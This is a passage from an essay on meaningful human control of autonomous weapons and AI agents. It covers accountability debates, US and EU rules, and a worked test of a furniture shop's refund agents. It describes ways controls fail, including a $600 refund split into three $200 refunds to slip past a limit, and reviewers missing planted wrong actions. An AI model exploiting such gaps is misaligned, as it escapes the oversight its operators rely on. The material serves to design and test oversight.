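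The moral case for action-level oversight is clearest when a machine may kill someone. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human dignity requires life-and-death decisions to come from a human intention. Heller replies that a weapon only carries out targeting rules that people wrote, so those people decided whom it would kill.

Someone who approves the rule "attack anyone firing a rifle" hasn't considered the particular man who is firing to protect his goats. A person who looks at him might find a reason to spare him that the rule omits. Heller rightly notes that much killing in war already happens at a distance, without anyone looking at the target like this, but that may be a reason to criticise long-range killing rather than to remove the person from more attacks.

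This argument is weak for most AI agents. Nobody's dignity depends on whether a person approved a $20 refund or the deletion of a temporary file. Policy-level oversight is acceptable in such cases if the possible losses are small and people can correct them. Policy-level oversight is harder to justify if an agent stops someone's welfare payments or refuses them medicine. The person affected should be able to have a person examine the case before the decision takes effect.

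### Who answers for harm that nobody chose?

Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police officers. Nobody ordered this, and the commander didn't know the weapon could make such a mistake. A court generally can't convict someone of a war crime without proof of intent, knowledge or, in some cases, recklessness.

Amoroso and Tamburrini describe an accountability gap in which the commander can blame the software and the programmers can say that they couldn't test every battlefield situation. Making the state pay compensation wouldn't close the gap, because compensation doesn't publicly declare that the act was wrong, as punishing a person does. They therefore want someone to approve the attack or have real power to veto it, so that a court can hold that person responsible.

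Heller, who uses the example of the uniforms, thinks critics exaggerate the gap. Involving many people can even narrow it, because the programmer may have known about the problem when the commander didn't. If nobody knew, there is a gap, but there is also one when a soldier honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank. For Heller, the important question is whether autonomous weapons cause such cases more often than soldiers do.

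This is a good answer to the claim that only machines create the problem, but it overlooks the incentive not to test. A company that skips testing saves money, and its staff can later truthfully say they didn't know about the fault. Under tracing, managers who release an untested machine are responsible for that earlier choice, like the drunk driver, even if they couldn't foresee the exact harm. Cummings would also end US weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

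It would be unfair to blame a supervisor who had no time to act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal responsibility require only a causal link to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company could therefore owe customers compensation for an agent's mistake even if the employee who had two seconds to stop it owes nothing. For this to work, the company should record who set each limit, who knew about failed tests and who could have delayed the release.

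### What the rules require when there is no time

US military policy covers weapons that leave little time for a decision. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials normally have to review autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop reports that operator-supervised systems are exempt from this review if they defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target objects, not people. The directive sets no minimum time for the operator to veto the system's actions.

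The 2023 exemption also covers the defence of drones and robotic vehicles, which the 2012 version did not. The moral case for this addition is weaker, because a crew might accept a small risk of hitting a friendly aircraft to save 100 people on a base, but it should not accept the same risk to save an empty vehicle, unless losing the vehicle would endanger soldiers.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the 2012 version allowed senior officials to override its restrictions. The rules may have changed again. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by September 3) and annual reviews after that.

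No treaty sets a common standard for meaningful human control. In November 2026, the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva but could not agree to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). More than 100 states wanted a new law, but every state had to consent, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. The states settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The existing law of war requires precautions before an attack, but no treaty specifies how long a person must have to veto one.

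The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and bring them to a safe stop. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many coding agents will fall outside the high-risk category.

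Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks and autonomy and aims to prevent or minimise harm. It doesn't state how quickly a person must be able to intervene, but a stop button would probably not be enough if the harm always happens before anyone can press it. The developer would then have to slow the system down or build limits into it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a non-binding set of research priorities, accepts that people can't approve every agent action. It recommends a human decision for risky or irreversible ones. If such an action leaves no time for that decision, a person has to make it earlier, for instance before the agent gets access to a payment system.

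### A practical test

None of these rules or theories provides a measurement of control, so the owner of a machine needs to test the arrangement:

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Hides wrong actions among ordinary requests for approval, without letting them take effect | Reviewers approve too many wrong actions, or refuse too many correct ones |
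| Timed drills | Simulates a fault without warning and times the response until the harm would have stopped | Any response takes longer than the time budget |
| Deliberate breaches | Tries to exceed every limit, including by splitting an action or using another route | Any attempt succeeds |
| Live stop | Stops the real system during ordinary work | Actions continue past the deadline, or staff can't restart the system safely |
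| Information, authority and an alternative | Asks the person in charge to explain a pending action and then refuse it | The person can't tell what it would do, needs permission to refuse it, or has no workable way to continue without it |

The owner should set the pass marks before the test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. Someone who doesn't profit from the machine should run the test. The machine's wrong actions should be as rare in the test as they are in ordinary use.

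Good results on one test can't make up for failure on another. A stop button that works perfectly is useless if the supervisor isn't allowed to press it. If an action leaves no time to intervene, no supervisor can pass the timed drill, so the owner shouldn't count the supervisor as a safeguard against that action. Its safety then depends on the limits, and a successful breach of those limits is enough to show that people don't control the action.

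A supervisor's authority is easy to overstate. A job description may give them the power to stop the machine, but an evaluator learns more by finding out who last used that power and what happened to them. If their manager reprimanded them for stopping the machine over a false alarm, the next supervisor will hesitate to stop it.

### Testing a fleet of agents

Suppose a furniture shop has 40 AI agents that answer customers and issue refunds. Only refunds over $200 need a supervisor's approval. Software limits total refunds to $1,000 a minute. The shop has decided that no single fault may cost more than $10,000, so its staff have 10 minutes from the first wrong refund to stop the fault.

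Supervisors receive about 2,000 requests for large refunds a month. Over one month, the tester adds 29 wrong requests, some of which differ from correct ones in a single fact, such as whether the customer has already received a replacement sofa. With 29 wrong requests, a perfect score is meaningful because a team that catches only 90% of wrong requests has about a 5% chance (0.9^29) of catching them all.

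| Test | Pass mark | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Supervisors refuse all 29 wrong requests and at most 5% of correct ones | They refuse 21 wrong requests and 2% of correct ones | Fail |
| Timed drills | All 20 take at most 10 minutes | 18 take 4 minutes each, but two at night take 14 and 17 | Fail |
| Deliberate breaches | Software blocks all 12 attempts | It blocks 11, but pays a $600 refund as three refunds of $200 | Fail |
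| Live stop | No refund goes out more than a minute after the stop | The last one goes out after 40 seconds, and the restart works | Pass |
| Information, authority and an alternative | Every supervisor has all three | Night supervisors have to phone a manager before they stop the agents | Fail |

The shop doesn't have meaningful control of its agents. Staff are slowest to stop faults at night, and a real fault that lasted 17 minutes could cost $17,000. A summary could make the results look reassuring, because the average drill took about 5 minutes, half the time available.

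The phone call probably explains the slow drills. The shop should let night supervisors stop the agents on their own judgement and promise not to punish them for an honest false alarm. Until new drills confirm that this works, the shop could lower the limit on refunds to $580 a minute, so that even a 17-minute delay would cost no more than $9,860.

The split refund requires a limit per order. The software should add up the order's refunds and ask a supervisor once the total exceeds $200.

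Telling supervisors to pay more attention might not help them catch the planted errors. Suppose seven of the eight requests they missed involved a replacement sofa, and only the warehouse's records showed that the customer had received it. The supervisors would have lacked the information they needed, and the shop should add those records to their screens. Better still, the software could check the records and refuse these refunds, which would leave supervisors with fewer requests to judge.

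The agents also send emails, which nobody can take back. A supervisor who reacts in four minutes can't protect a customer whose address an agent has just sent to a stranger. The shop therefore has to prevent such emails, for example by letting an agent see only the records of the customer it is serving. The tester can check this restriction by telling an agent to look up somebody else's address, using invented customers so that a failure harms no one.

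After making these changes, the shop should rerun all the tests with new planted errors, and repeat them whenever it changes the AI model, gives the agents a new tool or hires new supervisors.
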